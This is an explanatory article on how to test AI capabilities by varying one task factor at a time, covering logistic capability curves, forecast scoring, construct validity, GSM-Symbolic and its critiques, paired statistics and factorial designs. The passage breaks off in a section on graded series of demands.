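# Controlled Behavioural Tests of AI Capabilities: Changing One Factor at a Time and Predicting Untested Performance

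## Scores, capabilities and task demands

Controlled behavioural testing is a way of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A tester changes one aspect of a task, keeps the rest fixed, and observes how the system's performance changes. The method comes from experimental psychology, whose subjects include infants and animals that cannot describe their own abilities. Testers use it to explain why an AI system failed on a problem and to predict how it will do on problems it has not been tested on.

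Most published results about AI systems are average scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems with a scoring rule. The average is the share of problems that the system solved. These averages are easy to compute and often suffice for ranking systems on the same problems, but they are a poor guide to whether a system will solve any particular problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average doesn't show how the model's chance of solving a very easy AIME problem differs from its chance of solving a very hard one, and it poorly predicts the model's performance on other mathematics tests.

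### Items, tasks and demands

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes the main terms using the example of a system that navigates mazes. A single maze is an item, which Burden calls an "instance". The task is all the mazes that a tester can generate by setting the width, height, wall layout and goal position. Each complete combination of settings defines exactly one maze. The tester also decides, knowingly or not, how often each kind of maze appears, for instance by favouring mazes of a certain size.

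To measure performance on one maze, the tester runs the system through it repeatedly and records 1 for each solution within the time limit and 0 for each failure. The average of those numbers estimates the system's success rate on that maze. Performance on the task is the sum of the success rates on all the mazes, each weighted by that maze's share of the test. Changing the mix of mazes can therefore change the performance figure even when the system stays the same.

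A capability is an unobserved property of the system that helps explain its successes and failures across items. It can be broad, such as maze-solving ability, or narrower, such as handling obstacles or exploring efficiently. It can also be as simple as the size of the largest maze the system solves reliably. Demand is the amount of a capability that an item requires, stated on a scale. For the size capability, a maze's demand is its size. Burden argues for reporting capabilities over averages, but concedes that capabilities are harder to determine, because testers see only successes and failures on items that require several capabilities at once.

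A factor is an aspect of the task that the tester varies, and a confound is something that changes along with the factor and could explain the result by itself. Suppose a system fails more often as its mazes get bigger. Bigger mazes also tend to have longer routes, and under a fixed time limit a slow system will run out of time in mazes it could have solved with more time. Here, size is the factor and route length is the confound. The tester could increase the time limit in proportion to the route length, or build large mazes with short routes, and see whether the failures persist.

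### Two systems with the same score

A hypothetical memory test has ten items. The first requires the system to remember one object, the second two objects, and so on up to ten. The tester repeats the test many times with new objects, and two systems both score 60% overall. System A always succeeds with up to six objects and always fails with seven or more, while System B succeeds 60% of the time whatever the number of objects.

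| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, items with 1 to 10 objects | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast for a new item with 4 objects | near 100% | 60% |
| Forecast for a new item with 8 objects | near 0% | 60% |
| Average after adding ten items with 11 to 20 objects | 30% | 60% |
| Average after adding, instead, ten items with 1 to 5 objects | 80% | 60% |

A tester who knows only the averages must make the same forecast for both systems on four objects, and that forecast is badly wrong for A. Adding harder or easier items to the test also moves A's average between 30% and 80%, although A's memory limit, somewhere between six and seven objects, does not change.

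B's average stays at 60% because the number of objects does not affect B's success, but 60% is not necessarily a fixed property of B. B's failures may be due to chance or to a feature of the items that the tester has not recorded, such as how similar the objects are to one another. If similarity is the cause, a test with more look-alike objects would change B's average.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real data. They took about 3,800 questions that draw mainly on knowledge of the natural sciences, rated the demand of each on a scale from 0 to 5 and above, and gave them to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta. The model averaged 62% and had a 50% chance of success at a demand of 4.3. They calculate that including each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the 4.3 unchanged. This is partly arithmetic, since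 copying questions doesn't change the success rate at each level. Adding newly written hard questions would be a stronger test, because the 4.3 would stay the same only if the demand ratings capture what makes those questions hard.

A system's failures can depend on more than one task demand, or on none that a tester can find. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. The first fails on winding roads and the second in fog, so a forecaster can predict each one well from a single feature of the trip. Predicting the next two requires both features. The last two fail in scattered clusters of road and weather conditions, so predicting them would require a far more complicated rule, if one exists.

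### The logistic curve

To turn a pattern like A's into forecasts, testers commonly fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

Here d is the demand of the item and c is the capability level of the system, both on the same scale, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For a given slope a, the probability of success depends only on the gap c − d. When the gap is zero, exp(0) equals 1 and the probability is 1/2, so the capability level is the demand at which the system succeeds half the time, provided that nothing else prevents success. The probability approaches 1 for items with demands far below c and 0 for items with demands far above it. The slope a is a positive number that sets how sharply the probability falls as demand increases.

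The values c = 6.5 and a = 2 roughly describe system A. With them, the formula gives 99% for four objects, 73% for six, 27% for seven and 5% for eight. If the level c stays the same but the slope a is 0.5, the forecasts for four and eight objects are 78% and 32%. The curve approaches a true step like A's as the slope increases without limit.

A system with a level of 6.5 therefore can't be trusted on tasks up to 6.5, because it succeeds only half the time at that point. Solving the formula for P = 0.9 gives the demand at which it succeeds nine times in ten, d = c − 2.2/a, or about 5.4 objects in this case. Defining the level by an even chance of success is a convention from psychometrics, the study of mental testing, that AI researchers have widely adopted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports "time horizons", the length of software task, in human working time, at which a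 system succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats these as one case of a general method that would suit any benchmark whose tasks have an outside rating such as human working time.

System B shows how the level can mislead when the slope is not reported. No sensible level fits its flat 60% success rate, but a slope of 0.001 and a level of about 411 objects reproduce it almost perfectly. Anyone who read only the level would conclude that B has an exceptional memory. The formula also gives a probability of success close to zero for very hard items, but a blind guess at a question with four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so testers who use multiple-choice items have to allow for that floor.

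The logistic curve is the core of item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised exams. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that averaging scores also rests on a theory, the older classical test theory. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. Averaging also treats every item as equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates because their errors fall on different items. Jo and Wilson add that both theories were developed for human test-takers and share an assumption that AI systems violate. Rewording a question or changing a system setting often shifts an AI system's results systematically, whereas both theories treat such variation as random noise.

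Each curve describes a single capability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) extends the idea to several capabilities by estimating them together from the whole pattern of passes and failures.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast for an item is a probability, and the outcome is a pass or a fail. Testers check forecasts on held-out items, which they did not use to estimate the system's level. Three measures of forecast quality are common in this work.

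The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower scores are better.

- Forecasts of 0.9 for an item that the system passes and 0.2 for one that it fails give (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025.
- A forecast of 0.6 for both items gives (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

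- Suppose two successes had forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures 0.7 and 0.2. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.
- A forecaster who gives every item the same number ties every pair and gets 0.5, no better than guessing.

Calibration error measures how far forecast probabilities differ from observed success rates. The tester sorts items into bins by forecast, finds the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

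- If the system passes 70 of 100 items with a forecast of 0.8, and 30 of 100 with a forecast of 0.3, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.
- The calibration error is then 0.05.

The measures can disagree. Someone who forecasts system A's average, 0.6, for each of the ten memory items has a calibration error of zero, because A passes 60% of them, but an AUROC of only 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. Forecasts from the curve with c = 6.5 and a = 2 raise the AUROC to 1, its maximum, and lower the Brier score to 0.015. If the ten harder items are added and the forecaster still predicts 0.6 for every item, the calibration error rises to 0.3. Zhou and colleagues say that averages cannot distinguish successes from failures and are well calibrated only while the mix of items stays the same. AUROC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast leaves it unchanged.

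### What it is to have a capability

The formula treats c as a property of the system, like weight. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on philosophical work on human abilities to explain what such a claim means. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

For Harding and Sharadin, an output counts as a try at addition when the best explanation of it is that it is directed at adding the numbers. They do not mean that the model has a will. They propose a behavioural test with two parts: the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. Suppose a model is instructed to output 57 whatever the question,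 and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer of 57 is correct, but it would give the same answer to 24 + 34. The model was following the instruction, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

The conditional analysis holds that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it succeeds reliably across many items whenever its output is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for drawing words from the model's probabilities. Success must be reliable because a program that picks words at random will eventually produce any answer by luck. Requiring the output to be directed at the task rules out coincidental success, including answers the model memorised in training. The definition asks for success under only some set of conditions because a poor prompt or an auxiliary demand (something the item requires besides the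 capability under test) can hide a capability.

Under this analysis, testers discard outputs that were not directed at the task before they count successes. A tester who chose the filter after seeing the results could discard every failure, so Harding and Sharadin ask testers to register the filter in advance. They also accept that the evidence weakens as more outputs are discarded. Testers can try only so many prompts and settings, so a finding that a model lacks a capability remains provisional in a way that a finding that it has one need not. If two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same output for every possible input, no behavioural test can separate them, and a tester would have to look inside the model.

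"Reliably" also doesn't specify a probability of success. A capability level of c means an even chance of success on tasks with demand c, a better chance on tasks with lower demand, and a worse chance on tasks with higher demand.

### Whether capabilities are real

One objection to giving a capability a number is that it treats an abstraction as a concrete thing. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead warned against this mistake, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" or reification, in 1925. On this view, "navigational skill" is a convenient label for a pattern in behaviour, and a tester who reports a level of 6.5 has assigned a number to the label rather than measured a real thing.

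Burden replies that scientists constantly reify, often with good reason. Gravity and the centre of mass are hypothetical constructs, explanatory factors that nobody observes directly, and physics relies on them. Other reifications, such as a Mother Nature who abhors a vacuum, are less justified. Burden judges a reification by whether people share an understanding of what the construct means and whether it has construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its designers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. For AI, Burden puts most weight on the part of it called predictive validity, which is how well the construct forecasts later results.

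A forecast can succeed for the wrong reason, so accurate predictions alone don't validate a measure. Measures of one capability should also agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other capabilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If scores on one track scores on the other no better than they track scores on geography trivia, there is no basis for saying that the two benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that a test may leave out part of the construct, or that its results may depend on something unrelated to the construct. Burden gives an example that fits both problems. A well-known test of whether a system can recognise the sentiment of a text consists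 entirely of film reviews, so it covers little of what people mean by sentiment. A system with no grasp of sentiment could also do well on it by identifying the film's title and looking up its average rating.

Validity also depends on who takes the test. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read, so the score would not measure its intelligence. The opposite error, inferring from a high score an ability that the test-taker lacks, matters more for AI. Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes, are a good indicator of fluid intelligence in people, but computer programs that can do nothing else have outscored most people on them since the 1990s.

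In a review by Bean and colleagues, cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition. Slightly under half had no justification or evidence of validity.

Burden's reply leaves open how real a capability has to be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares several answers. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a measurement is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, because research into their inner workings has so far tied internal components mainly to narrow behaviours such as addition, and seldom to anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's original account, in which a construct gets its meaning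 from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a still less demanding definition, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items.

This dispute matters little for forecasting, because a stable pattern supports a forecast whatever its cause. It matters more for explanation, because if a capability level only summarises passes and failures, then saying "the system failed with eight objects because its level is 6.5" comes close to restating the failure. The explanation is more informative when the tester estimated the level beforehand from other items, since the result on the eight-object item could then have contradicted the estimate.

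### One success, several explanations

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals long before anyone tested a computer. Kozzy Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, retells a case that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. A cat used to open a latched door by jumping up to the handle, holding on with one forepaw, pressing the thumb-piece with the other and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood how the latch worked. Romanes suggested that she was copying people, using her paws as hands. She may also have found the movements by trial and error, or learned to perform them when she saw a door of a particular colour.

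All of these explanations fit what Romanes saw, and they would still fit if the cat opened the same door a hundred more times. Changing the door would help tell them apart. If an experimenter repaints it and changes nothing else, a cat that relies on the colour should fail, and the others should get through as before. If the experimenter instead fits a latch that has to be lifted, a cat that understands latches has a good chance of opening it. A cat that copies people should fail until she has watched somebody use the new latch, and one that has learned a fixed series of movements should fail and have to start learning again.

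Even then, the experimenter has to make sure the new latch differs from the old one only in how it moves. If it is also stiffer, a cat that understands how it works may be too weak to lift it.

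## Comparing tasks that differ in one respect

Two latches that differ only in how they move are a minimal pair, meaning two items that are alike except in one respect. If the cat repeatedly opens one and fails to open the other, the likely reason is how the latch moves. Testers of language models write such pairs as text. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, discusses a well-known pair from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles from 2012. In one item, the system reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and must say what is too small. The other item replaces "small" with "large", which changes the right answer from the suitcase to the trophy. A system that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun passes the first item and fails the second.

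Editing one word can still change more than one thing. In another sentence that Ivanova discusses, a racecar zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast". A system could answer that "it" refers to the racecar without understanding the sentence, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. More than 10% of the original Winograd items could be solved this way.

### Making a minimal pair

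Suppose a tester wants to know whether larger numbers make a model fail, and takes a children's arithmetic problem as an example. A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the number of toys to 62, so the tube held 14 balls.

1. Name the factor, which here is the size of the numbers.
2. List what must stay fixed: the story, the order of the sentences, the arithmetic steps, the question and the form of the answer.
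3. Make the edit. The tester raises the blocks from 31 to 131 and the total from 62 to 162.
4. Work out the answer again from the new text. The first three quantities now add up to 148, and 162 − 148 = 14, so the answer key still holds.
5. Compare the two versions for anything else that moved.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. With 87 blocks and a total of 118, the answer would also be 14, but the additions would involve more carrying. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reports an experiment in which the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on plain additions fell as the number of digits increased and, separately, as the number of carries increased. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, carries made no clear difference. An edit can also add a demand that the original lacked. Reordering the alphabet in a letter puzzle, a variation discussed in *On Evaluating Cognitive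 Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, may do this.

Testers who need thousands of pairs automate much of the checking. For *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model write 5,673 altered versions of 100 arithmetic problems. Automatic checks of the quantities and the meaning rejected 1,200 of them, about one in five. Language models also did part of this checking, and Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of their judgments with human ones.

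Some edits should leave the answer unchanged, and others should change it in a known way. Rewording the toy problem should leave the answer at 14, while raising only the total from 62 to 63 should change it to 15. A tester needs both kinds of edit, as in Harding and Sharadin's two-part test for addition.

### Sentence pairs, contrast sets and CheckList

BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, tests knowledge of English grammar with pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each whole sentence and counts a pass if the grammatical one is more probable. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one grammatical contrast. Comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels most of the other influences on their probabilities, such as length and the rarity of the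 word "casseroles". A difference in how common "disgust" and "disgusts" are could still affect the result. A tester can check for that by adding pairs with a singular subject, where "disgusts" is correct.

Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in the same year. People who know an existing benchmark take one of its items and make several small edits, most of which change the right answer. One item shows two photographs with the statement that two dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one of them. The edited statements change the dogs to cats, change two dogs to three, or give the dogs different colours. Models' accuracy on the edited items was as much as 25% lower than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every version correctly. This is stricter than accuracy because a model that relies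 on a shortcut will usually get at least one version wrong.

CheckList, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, also dates from 2020. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, cite it for the argument that average accuracy can hide systematic failures of particular capabilities. The tester draws up a grid of capabilities, such as handling negation or place names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. For a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, these might be:

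- a minimum functionality test, which is a simple item with a known answer, such as "I didn't love the food";
- an invariance test, such as changing Chicago to Dallas in a message that thanks an airline, which should leave the classification alone;
- a directional test, such as adding "You are lame" to the message, which shouldn't make the classification more positive.

The last two kinds work on text that nobody has labelled, because the tester only needs to know how the output should change.

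### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

Templates can produce any number of new versions of a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, including the one about the toys, into templates with variables for the names and numbers. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems that was probably in many models' training data. Each variable has a range, and conditions linking the variables ensure that the toys always add up to the total. The researchers filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They read ten samples from each template and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

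Another set of problems adds a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024) | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
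|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were replicating steps from their training data.

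Later tests found other explanations for much of this. In the published template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the original values of 62 and 14 never come up. The critics on ICLR Blogposts estimated how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right with the template's ranges and with smaller ones that include the original values. The difference was 4.5 percentage points, close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template.

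Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the numbers in the whole set and found that the new problems do contain larger ones. They then added each problem's digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text, to their statistical analysis. With digit load included, four of the eight models whose results had changed significantly on the new problems no longer showed a significant change. Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down arithmetic errors because two of their models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But when Długosz and colleagues had the models write Python code so that a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

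Some of the clauses meant to be irrelevant may have changed the correct answers, which casts doubt on the answer key. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of that test with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One clause failed because it described three of a basketball player's shots as later confirmed two-pointers, which could change the points total. Among those that passed was a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. On the 117 problems whose clauses passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points across the three models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

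This result supports the view that the models were making a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. The kiwi problem is a borderline case, since small kiwis are still kiwis but a person who mentions them may want them left out. However, a sample of 117 could miss a drop of a few points, and the filter may have favoured clauses that are easy to ignore. The two auditors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, also often disagreed about which clauses to keep. One kept 12% and the other 36%, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

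Golsefid's altered problems, which come from the same 100 originals, show more broadly how models from 2025 handle such changes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems and between 96% and 99% of the versions with paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences or padding. The scores on altered versions are averages that give more weight to the most heavily altered ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly steady, scoring 94% on the originals and 92% to 95% on the altered versions. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% on the originals to 68% with irrelevant sentences and 65% with padding.

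Both of the stronger models did worse when Golsefid appended conflicting instructions. o4-mini scored 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74%. That answer key is also open to dispute, because it isn't always clear which of two instructions the user wants the model to follow.

Some of Golsefid's edits made the problem impossible to answer, so the correct response was to say so. All four models flagged missing information in more than 90% of cases. Three of them, including o4-mini, flagged an impossible premise in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a number. However, the prompt told them to return a final number, which may have made them less likely to flag the problem. Repeating the test with and without that instruction would form another minimal pair.

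### Answers that are improbable as text

Matched tasks can also test a theory about why models fail. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this training would affect tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. One of their tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for every message, but the researchers expected models to do better when the decoded message was a probable piece of text.

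Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). Only one message fits a given cipher text, so P(input | output) should be enough to determine the answer. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages remain possible, and P(output) then favours the one that is most probable as a sentence.

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by starting with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second, less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They made the least probable set by shuffling the words within each sentence of the second set, keeping the first and last words in place. They checked that the enciphered texts were about equally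 probable in all three sets, so that the input's probability could not explain a difference in results.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. It scored 97% and 53% when reversing the order of the words in a sentence, and 83% and 28% when translating from Pig Latin. The least probable sentences were shuffled and ungrammatical, so the two extremes differ in grammar as well as probability. In a narrower test, the researchers changed a single word, so that a correct answer might mention a bridge "of their owl". GPT-4 gave the likelier sentence, with "own", more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence for the theory, which predicted the specific wrong answer as well as the failure.

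A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 but was still sensitive to the probability of the answer. It also tended to generate more text before answering when the answer was improbable. The amount of text can reveal a difference in difficulty that accuracy does not. For example, o1-preview scored almost 100% at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it generated far more text when using the second letters, which is the rarer task.

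### Analysing pairs

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 pairs, each with an original problem and a variant.

| | Variant passed | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passed | 120 | 32 | 152 |
| Original failed | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The model scores 76% on the originals and 64% on the variants, a gap of 12 points. The standard error measures how far such a gap would typically stray from its true value if the tester drew a new sample of problems. If the originals and variants were unrelated sets, it would be

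√(0.76 × 0.24/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The two sets are related, because a problem that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. Taking the difference within each pair removes that shared difficulty. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the original passed, c for those in which only the variant passed, and n for all the pairs. The standard error is then

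√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(40 − 2.88)/200 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 6 to 18 points with the paired formula and about 3 to 21 without it. The tester would need about 445 problems in each set to match the paired precision with unrelated sets.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 40 pairs with different outcomes, since the other 160 don't favour either version. If the edit made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to favour either version. They split 32 to 8, so the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 24²/40 = 14.4. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 trials.

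Language models often give different answers when a tester repeats the same question. A model that solves each version of a problem 70% of the time will pass one and fail the other in 42% of single comparisons. Averaging several runs of each item reduces this noise. In the example with 200 pairs, the differences within pairs have a variance of 0.186. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from run-to-run chance. Ten runs of each item cut that part to 0.012 and the standard error from 3.0 to 2.0 points. Further runs can't bring the standard error below 1.8, because the remaining variance comes from real differences between the pairs. Only adding more pairs can reduce it further. Treating the ten runs of 200 pairs as 2,000 separate pairs would give a standard error of 1.0, about half the correct value.

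GSM-Symbolic raises the same difficulty, since its 5,000 problems come from only 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the scores on their 50 regenerated sets, and they found significant differences for most of the models they plotted. But a model with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points on 100 problems. The researchers also treated the spread of the 50 scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Gemma2-9b, the standard deviation of those scores was 3.0 points, which is less than the 4.1 or so that chance alone would produce if the problems were independent.

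The critics on ICLR Blogposts had no results for individual questions, so they had to use an unpaired test. Of 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be clerical errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Llama3-8b (the model that did better) and Gemma-7b (one of the three that did worse) each have exactly the same average and spread on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences they reported are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

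Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and kept the result for every question. They fitted a logistic model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average when no model has changed. The other 12 models may also have changed, because with 100 templates a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance.

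### Effects that appear only in combination

Changing one factor at a time shows the effect of each change from a single starting point. Suppose a model has these success rates on questions about a text:

| | No negation | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 95% | 92% |
| Long text | 93% | 55% |

Lengthening the text alone lowers the model's score by 2 points, and adding a negation alone lowers it by 3. If the losses simply added together, the model would score 90% with both changes, but it scores 55%. Lengthening the text therefore lowers the score by 37 points when the negation is present. This is an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and testing each change separately would not reveal it.

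Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. On the logistic curve, a fixed drop in capability lowers success by few percentage points when success is near 100% and by many when it is near 50%. Two changes can therefore have little effect on easy items and a noticeable effect on hard ones without affecting each other. To check for this, a tester can add the effects on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, this predicts 89% success for the combination, so the 55% result shows an interaction on either scale.

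McCoy and colleagues tested how well o1-preview decoded messages, varying both the probability of the decoded message and the cipher, which was either the common rot-13 or the rare rot-12. The model did about equally well with both ciphers on the most probable messages, but better with the common one on less probable messages. Someone who tested only the most probable messages would have concluded that the choice of cipher made no difference. McCoy and colleagues attribute the similar scores on those messages to a ceiling effect, in which the task was too easy for a difference to show.

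A fully crossed design tests every combination of factor levels. With two levels per factor, three factors need 8 versions of each problem, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. Golsefid used six kinds of edit that preserve the answer, at five strengths each, and applied them separately. Crossing them would require 46,656 versions of each problem, counting no edit as a sixth level of each kind. Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. In a two-by-two design, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of either factor's average effect, so measuring it equally precisely requires about four times as many items.

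Fractional designs test a chosen subset of the combinations, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Suppose the tester adds a third factor, typing errors, that has no effect. A half-size design could consist of four versions: typing errors alone (95% success), long text alone (93%), negation alone (92%), and all three together (55%). The two versions with typing errors average 75% and the other two 92.5%, so typing errors appear to lower the success rate by 17.5 points, when the whole drop comes from the combination of long text and negation. With five factors, testing a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations avoids this mistake. It separates every single-factor effect and every two-factor interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

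In a 2026 evaluation, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models whose performance had changed significantly both the original and regenerated problems with each of five prompts. These were the original worked examples, two rewordings in plain English and two prompts that asked for Python code. In five of the models, the change was significant only with the original prompt. In Phi-2, it persisted with both rewordings but disappeared when the model wrote code, which suggests weak arithmetic. In Gemma-2b, it persisted with the simpler rewording but disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading. Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2b has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object.

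These comparisons are suggestive, but the researchers analysed each prompt separately. With a standard error of 2.9 points, a drop of 6 points is statistically significant and a drop of 5 is not, although the two are nearly the same. A direct test would analyse all the prompts together and estimate the interaction.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) combines changes to the content of the problems with GSM-Symbolic's new names and numbers. Comparing the original problems, each change alone and both changes together makes a two-by-two design. The combination lowered accuracy more than either change alone. Two independent effects would also produce this result, so it shows an interaction only if the combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops.

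Changing one factor at a time is enough when the tester is asking about a single factor and the other conditions will stay the same, for instance whether a new prompt layout will disrupt a system that always handles the same kind of document. It can also reveal a weakness, since a model whose score falls from 95% to 55% when only negation is added clearly has a problem with negation. It can't show that a system will cope with several changes at once. A simple precaution is to add one version that contains all the changes. If its score is close to the one predicted from the separate losses, large interactions are less likely, although two of them could cancel out. If the score is far lower, the tester can test combinations of the factors to find the one responsible.

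## Raising a single demand step by step

A minimal pair compares only two points on a scale. Suppose system A can remember about six objects, and a tester gives it some items with four objects and some with eight. It passes nearly all of the four-object items and fails nearly all of the eight-object items, so the number of objects clearly matters. But a system with a limit of five or seven objects would give the same result. A graded series raises the demand in steps while everything else stays fixed, which shows where the success rate falls to half and how sharply it falls.

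### Choosing the levels and fitting the curve

Suppose the tester uses 25 items at each of four levels, and system A passes 24 of the items with five objects, 18 with six, 7 with seven and 1 with eight. To fit the logistic curve, the tester finds the capability level c and slope a that make these results most probable. These are c = 6.5 and a = 2.0, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.37. With a hundred items, the tester has estimated the level to within about 0.3 of an object.

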